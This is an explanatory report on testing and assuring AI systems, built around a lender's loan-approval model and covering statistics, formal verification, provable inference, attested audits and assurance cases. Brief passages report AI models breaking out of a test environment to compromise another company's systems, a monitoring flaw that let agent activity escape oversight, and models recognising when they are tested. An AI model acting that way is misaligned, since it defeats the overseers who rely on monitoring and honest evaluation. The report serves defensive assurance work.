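Here 0.025 is the average of the two error rates, and 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². At ten minutes a file, checking 3,900 cases takes 650 hours. By the same rule, a supplier needs about 3,000 tasks for each version to detect a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, so its own tests can miss a small decline.

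Officers can check immediately whether a recommendation follows the credit policy, but the lender may have to wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays. Suppose the lender approves 500,000 loans a year, and the share that default within a year rises from 2% to 3%. It makes the 3,900 new loans needed for the comparison in about three days, but must wait another year to see how many default. During that year it approves another 500,000 loans, and 5,000 more of them than usual will default. If each loan is $20,000, the lender will have lent $100 million to those additional defaulters before the comparison is complete.

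Checking an earlier outcome can shorten the delay. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests comparing a model's predictions of 30-day survival with survival after five days. The lender could use missed first payments in the same way. But this works only while early payments still predict later ones, and a fraudster might make the first few payments to avoid attention.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that the lender uses to judge it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If staff treat the patient and prevent it, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Similarly, if the lender offers easier terms to borrowers rated as risky, some will repay because of the help, and an accurate score will look too pessimistic. Acting on a prediction can instead make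 it look more accurate. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that a sepsis alert may do this by prompting tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis.

Retraining on recent data is the obvious response to a decline in performance, but it has to wait until recent outcomes are known, and the system must then be tested again, as after any repair. Regulators have begun to plan for such updates and for continued checks. US authorities approve plans for changes to medical devices before the changes are made, and the EU has rules on monitoring after release.

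### How well earlier tests predict later performance

Before release, the lender can use old data to test whether the system's performance declines over time. It can run the system on applications from successive periods after the model's training data ends and see whether errors increase. Vela and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with many starting dates and choosing the model that stays most stable. This is more informative than a single test on recent data, but it covers only the changes in the archive. If the archive contains no recession, the test can't show how the system handles one. The models that performed well for a year and then broke down would have passed any test that covered only one year.

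Tests at other sites can reveal whether a system depends on local habits. The lender could try the system on files from several branches or regions, including some not used in its development. Epic's experience suggests that the number of sites matters less than how closely the tests match real use. Epic tested both versions of its sepsis model at three sites, but only the second version's results were close to what outsiders later found. The four health systems in the later study of that version had each adjusted the model to their own patients, so their results don't show how it would perform without adjustment.

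The lender can also simulate a shift by giving some test cases more weight. Suppose 300 of its 3,000 clean tests came from self-employed people. If all the undetected failures were in that group, as many as 3/300, or 1%, of the group's applications could fail. This fits the overall limit of 1 in 1,000 while the group makes up a tenth of applicants. If the group grew to half of all applicants, the limit would rise to 1 in 200, or 5,000 failures a year instead of 1,000. The lender can calculate this before release and test more self-employed applicants if the figure is too high.

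This calculation assumes that the system will treat each kind of applicant as it did in the tests, so it covers only a change in the mix of applicants. To simulate concept drift, the lender would have to guess how the link between applicants' files and repayment will change. It could assume that defaults double in one industry and estimate how much money it would lose, but the estimate would be only as accurate as that assumption.

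## Mathematical proof as an alternative to testing

A test tries one input at a time. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Similarly, nobody could try every number x to confirm that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1, but multiplying out the left side proves it for all of them.

A neural network with fixed parameters is a long series of arithmetic operations, so its properties can be proved by working through those operations from input to output, without understanding why training produced those parameter values. This is difficult because there are so many operations and because the property to be proved is hard to state.

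### Interval bounds on a tiny network

Many networks consist mainly of multiplications, additions and a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. A tiny network with inputs a and b could calculate

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose a and b can each be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. To find out how large y can get, interval bound propagation works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

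1. The lowest possible value of a − b is 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, and the highest is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. The same limits apply to b − a.
2. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so each of the two terms lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. Their sum, y, lies between 0 and 0.4.

These three steps prove that y is at most 0.4 for infinitely many pairs of inputs. The method is sound, meaning that its upper bound is never below the true maximum, but the bound can be loose. Here y is the distance between a and b, so its true maximum is 0.2. The method gave 0.4 because it added 0.2 twice, although a − b and b − a can't both be positive.

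Looseness matters when someone wants to prove a particular limit. The bound of 0.4 proves that y never exceeds 0.5, but it can't prove that y never exceeds 0.3, although this is also true. The counterexample a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 refutes the claim that y never exceeds 0.1. When the bound is too loose, a tool can't tell a true claim from a false one until it finds a counterexample or a tighter bound.

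We can tighten the bound by splitting the inputs. Cutting each input's range in half, at 0.5, gives four smaller boxes. Interval bounds give a maximum of 0.2 in each box, which is exactly right. But the number of boxes doubles with each additional input. Halving the ranges of 20 inputs gives about a million boxes, and a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs.

Another method bounds each ReLU with a straight line. Write t for a − b. When t is between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(t) is at most 0.5t + 0.1, and ReLU(−t) is at most −0.5t + 0.1. Adding the two lines cancels t, so the sum of the two ReLUs is at most 0.2. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true values accumulate from layer to layer, so tools also split a ReLU into two cases, one for positive inputs and one for negative. With 50 such ReLUs there could be 2^50 cases, or about a quadrillion, but tools avoid checking most of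 them individually because a single bound can settle a whole group.

### What verification tools can handle

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest for such tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit within which the tool must prove the property or find a counterexample. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and refuting it in 1,082.

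The tools are improving. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same tool settled 3,164 of the next year's 3,373 main-track problems, or 94%. Vibecheck, a new entrant that its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows the winner's 2026 results on five types of network that appeared in both years.

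| What the network does | Parameters | Property to prove | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule for all inputs in stated ranges | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sorts sentences sent to chatbots into two classes | 4,000 | The class is right throughout a region around rewordings of one sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
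| Predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction stays within limits, or moves in the right direction, when sensor readings change | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sorts small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Slight changes to the pixels don't change the class | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Sorts photographs | 138 million | Slight changes to chosen pixels don't change the class | 18 | 0 | 0 |

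When researchers first posed the aircraft problems, some took days to solve, and attempts on others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes each. The share of refuted properties is not a failure rate, because contributors often pick problems for their difficulty.

The sentence networks are the most similar to the loan system, but they rely on a separate language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, which the small network then classifies. The proof covers a box of such lists, but not the language model or a rewording whose list falls outside the box.

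A network that can be verified may also be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers whose special training made them easier to verify. One classified 84% of test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For another classifier, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

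Even a completed proof can be wrong about the running program, because many proofs treat arithmetic as exact while computers round numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. Verification tools also have bugs. In 2026, the organisers of a competition for these tools marked one of the winner's answers as incorrect. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

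### Randomised smoothing

For larger networks, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a different kind of guarantee in 2019. Their method, randomised smoothing, runs the network on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. It doesn't follow the network's arithmetic.

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the most common answer on a share p of noisy copies, and p is more than half, that answer stays the most common one for every change to the input smaller than

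radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the average a point must be for a share p of a bell curve to lie below it. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

The formula holds because a small change to the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. If the input moves a distance r, the share p can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. A move of 0.25 could reduce 99% to about 91%. A move of 0.58 could reduce it to 50%, where another answer might become the most common.

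The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a small picture with 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.58 allows one value to change by almost 0.58, or all of them to change by about 0.01. The guarantee doesn't cover turning the picture slightly, which can change many values by a lot. It applies only to the combined answer from the noisy copies, not to the original network's answer. If the combined answer is wrong, it stays wrong for every change within the radius.

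Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the tester estimates it from a sample. By the 3/n rule, if 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99, and equally confident in the radius. Each radius applies to only one input. For the loan system, the main obstacle is that text has no equivalent of slight noise, since changing "employed" to "unemployed" adds only two letters but reverses the meaning.

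### Bounds for language models

A language model has far more parameters than the contest networks, and its answers to the same prompt can vary. But anyone who can see the model's probabilities can explore its possible answers to a given prompt as a tree. Each run of the model gives the probability of every possible next piece of text, and multiplying these probabilities along a branch gives the probability of a whole answer.

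*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this tree to prove lower and upper limits on the probability that an answer to one prompt passes a test oracle. The oracle must always give the same verdict on the same answer. Suppose the loan system should refuse a certain application and replies with a single word. The first run gives "refuse" a probability of 90% and "approve" 6%, with the remaining 4% spread over other words. The chance of a correct answer is then between 90% and 94%. If "decline" makes up 3% of that 4% and the oracle accepts it too, the lower limit rises to 93%. BEAVER always explores the most probable open branch next, and the limits are valid whenever it stops.

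Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using oracles for leaked private data, insecure code and toxic text. They called a prompt risky if the probability of a bad answer exceeded a chosen threshold. With BEAVER, they proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as with a sampling-based method on the same budget. They also placed requests inside randomly selected hostile instructions. For every model and task, at least 42% of such instructions made the request risky, with 95% confidence. The 42% figure is statistical because it extends proofs about single prompts to prompts they didn't examine.

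Long answers make it harder to prove that a model is safe. If an answer has 100 pieces and each has a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000, so an enormous number of branches would remain open and the upper and lower limits would stay far apart. Proving that a model is unsafe can be easier. For example, if a partial answer contains someone's bank details, every possible continuation counts as a leak.

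Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use this asymmetry in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They prove a lower limit on the probability that a model will respond to one fixed prompt with an answer, up to a given length, that an oracle classes as harmful. They use a pattern in the model's internal activity to steer the search towards harmful answers, then add up the true probabilities of those they find. A bad guess about the pattern weakens the limit but can't make it false. They obtained limits above zero for what they call state-of-the-art models, even where the probability of harm was very small. Their upper limit is only statistical, so, as Wadhwa and colleagues point out, the method can prove that a model is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe.

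Proofs about single applications would add little to what the lender knows about its overall failure rate, because its 3,000 random tests already allow for varying outputs and the proofs would still cover only a sample of applications. Such proofs would help more against an applicant who resubmits the same forged file. If the lender proved that the file has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of approval on each attempt, the chance of at least one approval in 100 attempts would be at most about 10%.

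Some companies also screen prompts and answers with a guardrail classifier, a separate model that detects harmful text. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) built three such classifiers for toxic text on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tried to verify them in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. The largest has 8 billion parameters, but the proofs cover only the last step, in which the classifier turns a list of internal numbers into a score.

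They collected these lists for 10,000 toxic texts and drew boxes around them. The property to prove was that every point in a box scores above the threshold for harmful text. The last step is a weighted sum followed by a function that preserves order, so interval bounds give the exact minimum score in each box. For example, if two internal numbers lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and have weights of 2 and −1, the lowest possible sum is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6, or 0.2.

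Every box failed for all three classifiers, because each contained points that the classifier would treat as harmless. This doesn't prove that a toxic text can get through, because Kezins and colleagues couldn't turn those points back into text, and some may not correspond to any text. A pass would also have proved little for Llama-3.1-8B, because a single box around its toxic examples contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had set aside.

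They also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clusters and calculated how likely a point from each cluster was to score above the threshold. At the threshold that best separated toxic from harmless text, the coverage of these probabilistic certificates was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% with a much more cautious threshold. But these figures depend on how well the clusters represent toxic text.

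### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Proofs about a model's outputs don't show what those outputs do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose adding this step. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
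- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation that others can inspect.

For the lender, the world model could include a maximum fall in a borrower's income during a loan. The specification could require that debts never exceed 40% of income. The verifier would then have to prove that every approved loan meets this requirement for any fall in income up to that maximum.

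Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in high-risk systems. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

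*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, disputes the proposal. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used testing tool and likes formal verification, but thinks its advocates promise too much. Even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for tools to verify, and a proof that treats rounded numbers as exact establishes little about the real program. Adding a world model doesn't help, because someone must then show that it matches the world: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather examine the specific threats directly.

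BEAVER's results on a model with 70 billion parameters don't contradict this, because BEAVER runs the model on one prompt and adds up probabilities. It doesn't analyze how the parameters would behave on all prompts.

Other critics stress that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. Engineers used formal verification on software for the lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain bugs in the code, but not a broken transistor or a failure during the physical landing. An exact model of how an AI system affects people would need data about human bodies and minds that nobody can collect. A specification is also hard to write for harms such as misinformation, since even a genuine photograph can mislead in the wrong context.

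Supporters of the proposal reply that a world model needn't be exact. It only has to include everything that could happen, even if it also includes things that couldn't. To rule out a dangerous virus, for instance, they would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, rather than simulate a whole human body. They would reject any virus with such a protein, even though this would also reject some useful gene therapies. They would watch the system in use and switch to a simpler backup if events contradicted the world model. They say they don't aim to prove properties of large AI models themselves, and they don't consider natural language a promising area for the approach. Critics have asked to see a working demonstration.

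This meets the demand for exactness, but a cautious world model has the same weakness as a loose interval bound. Suppose an applicant earns $3,000 a month and would owe $900 a month, or 30% of income. If the world model allows income to fall by up to 20%, the debts reach at most 37.5% of income and the lender can approve the loan. If it allows a fall of 30%, they could reach 43% and the lender must refuse. If it allows borrowers to lose all their income, the lender can't approve anyone. Mathematics can't determine which fall the lender should allow. Even supporters expect little for systems that read free text, as the loan system does.

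### A proven guard around an unproven model

Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI "speculative" and recommend relying on the AI as little as possible. Engineers would build a simpler system, called a guard, that checks the AI's behaviour while it runs and blocks anything unacceptable. They could then verify the guard by conventional methods and leave the AI unproven.

The lender could use the few lines of ordinary code suggested earlier as a defence against hidden instructions. This guard takes the applicant's debts and income from official records and applies one rule:

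approve only if the model recommends approval and debts ≤ 0.4 × income

The proof is short. If debts exceed 40% of income, the second condition is false, so the system doesn't approve the loan, whatever the applicant writes or the model outputs. The lender still has to check that the code implements the rule and that nothing can bypass it, but both tasks are much smaller than verifying a language model.

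The guard prevents one kind of failure, but it can't correct a wrongful refusal because it never turns a refusal into an approval. It also depends on how income is recorded. If an employer reports income directly, the guard can read the number from a database. A freelancer may have only scanned invoices and a written explanation, and another AI model may have to work out the income from those.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that in many systems it is hard to build a guard that doesn't need AI to perceive its surroundings. A self-driving car's guard can calculate a safe braking distance, but something must first recognise the vehicle ahead. They suggest several layers of protection, in which a guard that uses some AI would have its own guard and the last layer would be conventional software. They also suggest using components that work in different ways, and restricting each to a narrow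 set of conditions.

The lender could have two different models read each freelancer's documents and send the file to a loan officer if their income figures differ by more than 5%. If each model misreads 1% of files and their mistakes are independent, both will misread about one file in 10,000. But two models with similar training data may well misread the same blurred invoice in the same way. The lender would have to run tests to measure how often this happens, so it would again depend on sampling for the part it can't prove.

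### Bias, vulnerabilities and degradation as provable properties

A narrow promise about bias can be proved: two applications that differ only in the applicant's stated sex must get the same recommendation. This compares two runs of one network, which the 2026 contest's new format for stating properties can express. A tool might prove the promise for a small network that reads a fixed set of numbers. The lender could also guarantee it by deleting the applicant's stated sex from every file before the model reads it. Neither the proof nor the deletion would rule out a gap in average approval rates between groups, because dialect or a short credit history can still affect the result. That gap depends on who applies, so a proof about it would have to assume a particular mix of applicants.

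Freedom from vulnerabilities is the property best suited to formal verification, because it is already a claim about every input. The lender can prove that the guard will block every loan when the recorded debts are above the ceiling, whatever text it is given, but it can't prove that every forged application will fail. That would require a mathematical rule that separates forged files from genuine ones, and a good forgery may contain exactly what a genuine file would.

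Any proof that a system won't degrade depends on assumptions about the future. A proof about the guard remains valid as long as nobody changes its code, so the guard will still enforce the 40% ceiling next year. But if the lender lowers the ceiling to 35%, the guard will enforce the wrong rule. The lender can also prove conditional statements about performance, such as the earlier calculation of how the overall error rate rises with the share of self-employed applicants. The arithmetic is certain, but it relies on measured error rates for each group, which could be higher among next year's applicants.

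## What an outsider can check

Most people who rely on a test result can't repeat the test. Suppose the supplier ran the 3,000 tests itself, and the lender has only a report that the system passed them all. Before relying on that report, the lender needs answers to three questions:

- Did the supplier run the tests as described?
- Is the system it now provides the one it tested?
- Does the result support the claim that the system is safe to use?

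A supplier may call its result "verifiable" when it can answer only one or two of these questions. Cryptography and special hardware can establish which model was tested and how the test ran. Someone still has to examine the argument that the result supports the claim.

### Cryptographic proof of a test score

A cryptographic commitment binds a supplier to one model without revealing it. The supplier runs the model's parameters and a secret random number through a hash function and publishes the result. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any amount of data into a short string. Changing even one parameter would change the string, and nobody can feasibly find a second model that produces the same string. If the supplier publishes the string before the auditor chooses the test cases, the supplier can't later swap in a model trained on those cases.

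The supplier needs a zero-knowledge proof, as well as the commitment, to show that this model produced a particular answer. The proof lets a checker verify that the calculation is correct without seeing the model's parameters.

Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. If each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, recalculating C in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only three million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Running a language model consists largely of such multiplications. Proof systems extend these random checks to the whole calculation. They also let the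 checker work from the commitment instead of the parameters.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to scores for accuracy and fairness. For the loan system, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor publishes the test cases and the scoring rule.
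3. The supplier runs the model on each case and proves that the committed model gave each answer.
4. The supplier packages these proofs into a certificate for the score.
5. Anyone can check the certificate against the commitment and the test cases.

The certificate proves only that the committed model got this score on these cases. The supplier could use a different model for the lender's applications next month, so it would also have to prove that its live recommendations come from the committed model.

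This used to be too slow to be practical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The paper proposes a much faster check, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along a path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, but the client sees some of the model's parameters and checks only part of the calculation.

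Two newer systems, FlashProve and Sable, prove the whole calculation for larger models. Anthropic introduced FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and Solberg described Sable in *Sable* (2026). The table uses Solberg's figures for both, except for FlashProve's overhead, which comes from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes.

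| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 texts |
| Longest text measured | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times as long | 70 to 95 times as long |
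| Size of a proof | About 141 MB | About 19 MB |
| Hides the parameters | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply, including random choices | One token by default, and never the random choices |

If each application and its recommendation fit into 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, Sable could prove all 3,000 tests in about 77 hours on one processor, for about $190 at Solberg's price of 6.4 cents a proof. Proving the million recommendations the lender makes in a year would cost $64,000 and require three processors running all year. However, Solberg estimates that a supplier's secret parameters would leak after about 20,000 such proofs, or about a week's worth of the lender's recommendations. Sable therefore suits models whose parameters are already public. FlashProve hides the parameters, but its 1,024 tokens are too few for most loan files.

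Both systems also produce proofs for a modified version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies from machine to machine. With Sable, the most likely token differed between the modified Qwen2.5-32B and the original at about 14% of positions. Two other Qwen models scored less than 2 percentage points lower on standard benchmarks after modification. The lender should still run its tests on the modified version, because it may fail tests that the original passed.

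*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to avoid this problem with proofs for models as companies normally run them. The models are small so far, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

### Tests inside attested hardware

The alternative is to trust a chip that provides a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed section of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The chip holds a secret key from its maker and uses it to sign an attestation, a statement of which software the enclave is running.

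Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around such hardware:

1. The auditor and the supplier check the chip's signature to confirm that the enclave has started the software they agreed on.
2. The auditor sends in the test cases and the scoring program, and the supplier sends in the model. Both encrypt their material so that only the enclave can read it.
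3. The enclave runs the tests and calculates the score.
4. It signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the scoring program and the test cases, and publishes the statement in a public log.
5. In live use, another enclave loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the one in the log. It then signs each answer, so that the user can link the answer to the audited model.

The first four steps show that the agreed test ran on a particular model, and the fifth shows that the same model is now answering. The test cases also stay secret, so the supplier can't train on them, whereas South and colleagues' certificates use public inputs.

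The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with about 200 on a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its cost for ordinary processors without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times.

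They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the full version scored 58.9%. Their design lets a supplier audit a compressed copy and then deploy the full model, with an attestation that one came from the other. The lender would then know how the two models are related, but would still only have an audit score for the compressed copy, which it doesn't use.

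Everyone involved must trust the hardware vendor. Researchers have broken into enclaves, for instance by exploiting how the hardware addresses memory. Repeating the audit on several vendors' hardware makes a false result less likely, but gives an attacker more places to steal the model or the test cases.

### Detecting a substituted model

Without a proof or an attestation, the lender has to look for signs that the supplier has changed the model. A supplier or an intermediary might switch to a cheaper model, and Anthropic says the output alone is not a reliable way to tell. Song adds that customers can't verify a closed model's numerical precision, hidden instructions or amount of reasoning.

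A statistical comparison can detect some substitutions. Suppose the tested model's outputs are partly random, so that running it twice on the same files gives different recommendations for 2% of them. If today's system disagrees with the earlier recommendations on 5%, something has probably changed. About 600 files in each comparison give an 80% chance of detecting this difference, by the formula used earlier for comparing two error rates.

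A dishonest supplier could defeat this check by recognising the old test files and sending only those to the original model, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests. The lender can use new files if it has a copy of the original model to compare results with. Even then, a substitute that matches the original on ordinary files may fail on different rare files from those the original fails on.

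A checker who has the model's parameters can examine its internal activity as well as its answers. Solberg describes TOPLOC, a 2025 system in which the provider supplies a compact record of that activity. The checker runs the same input through its own copy of the model and compares the records, allowing for small rounding differences. This gives approximate, statistical evidence with far less computation than a full proof. It works for an open model, but a supplier that keeps its parameters secret would have to give an auditor a copy.

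These methods all certify a score or identify the model that produced it, but none can certify that the test was adequate. For example, one of New York's bias audits used randomly generated scores, and a supplier could still have produced a valid cryptographic proof of the audit's impact ratios.

### How much access an auditor needs

To judge whether a test was adequate, an auditor may need to examine the model or the company that built it. The table shows what an auditor could learn about the loan system at each of three levels of access.

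| Access | What the auditor can do | What this might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit applications and read the recommendations | Failures on the kinds of file the auditor thinks of trying |
| White-box | Also examine the model's parameters and internal activity | A trigger, or a sign that the model recognises tests |
| Embedded | Work inside the company with access to its systems, records and staff | Test files in the training data, failed runs missing from the report, or a live set-up that differs from the tested one |

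Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, little information and little time. An EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Apollo Research warns that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, could undermine assessments like those required under the EU's AI Act.

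Embedded access is newer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it escaped monitoring. METR judged the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure, so tests from outside would probably have missed it.

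The second case followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Even on site, they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

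The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay continuously, as resident inspectors do at US nuclear plants, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the staff they assess, so the researchers suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review the findings.

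The paper is mainly about how AI companies use their own models internally. It notes that testing a finished model before release usually requires only the ability to send it inputs. The lender's auditor could therefore run 3,000 loan files through the model from outside, but would need the supplier's records to find out how many earlier versions had failed on the same files.

### Who pays the auditor and chooses the tests

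Access is of limited use if the auditor has reasons to avoid reporting problems. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations that can become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, keep full editorial control, and avoid significant commercial ties and any payment that depends on the outcome.

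Even honest auditors' reports can mislead if the supplier chooses which ones to publish. Suppose the loan system fails on 1 in 1,000 applications. It has a 5% chance of getting through one auditor's 3,000 tests without a failure. If the supplier hires ten auditors, who each draw their own files, the chance that at least one reports no failures is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The supplier could publish that report and withhold the rest.

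An exit clause lets a company block publication of an auditor's findings, so a company could publish only the favourable ones. Charnock and colleagues discuss such clauses as a way to encourage companies to take part in audits, and suggest that the public should still learn the purpose and dates of a blocked audit. With that information, a lender that saw nine blocked audits and one clean report would have good reason to distrust the clean report.

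A company that chooses its own tests has similar influence, because it knows its system best and so knows which tests the system is likely to pass. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, head of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, would let developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them.

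In a partial compromise, companies provided METR with their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose but, according to Charnock and colleagues, had no power to approve the report itself.

Laws that require outside audits don't necessarily solve these problems. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law on hiring tools, which it says appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The lender can at least choose the test files itself, keep them secret from the supplier, pay the auditor a fixed fee and agree in advance to the result being published.

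### Building an assurance case

Even a good auditor with full access has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. An assurance case sets out that explanation so that others can challenge it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is material that establishes facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Reviewers look for defeaters, specific doubts that would invalidate a step in the case if they were true.

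The lender's main claim might be that, for the next six months, at most 1 in 1,000 applications from honest applicants will end in a failure. It would argue that 3,000 random tests without a failure support this limit at 95% confidence, provided that four further claims hold. The table gives hypothetical evidence for each claim and a defeater that a reviewer might raise.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater |
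|---|---|---|
| The test files resemble live applications | The lender drew them at random from last year's archive | The archive contains almost nothing from the new mobile app |
| The checkers notice every failure | Loan officers compared each recommendation with the credit policy | When the lender planted 100 wrong recommendations, the officers caught only 80 |
| The live system is the one tested | The supplier proves each recommendation against its commitment | The commitment covers the model, but not the instructions or the program that retrieves documents |
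| Conditions will stay similar for six months | The lender tracks applications and errors every week | A recession could change who applies and what their files look like |

The lender can answer a defeater by gathering more evidence or by narrowing the claim. For example, it could test files from a silent trial of the mobile app, or exclude the app's users from the claim for now. The supplier could add the instructions and the retrieval program to its commitment.

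The result from the planted mistakes is more serious because it shows that the main claim doesn't follow from the evidence. At that catch rate, as calculated earlier, 3,000 clean tests support a limit of only 1 in 800. The lender must either accept that limit or run 3,750 tests without a failure to support the main claim.

No test can rule out a recession, so the lender could state that its claim expires if the mix of applicants or the weekly error count moves outside set limits. Some risk would remain because these warnings come late, and a named person at the lender should decide whether to accept that risk. The lender needs a separate case for dishonest applicants, based on a red team's work.

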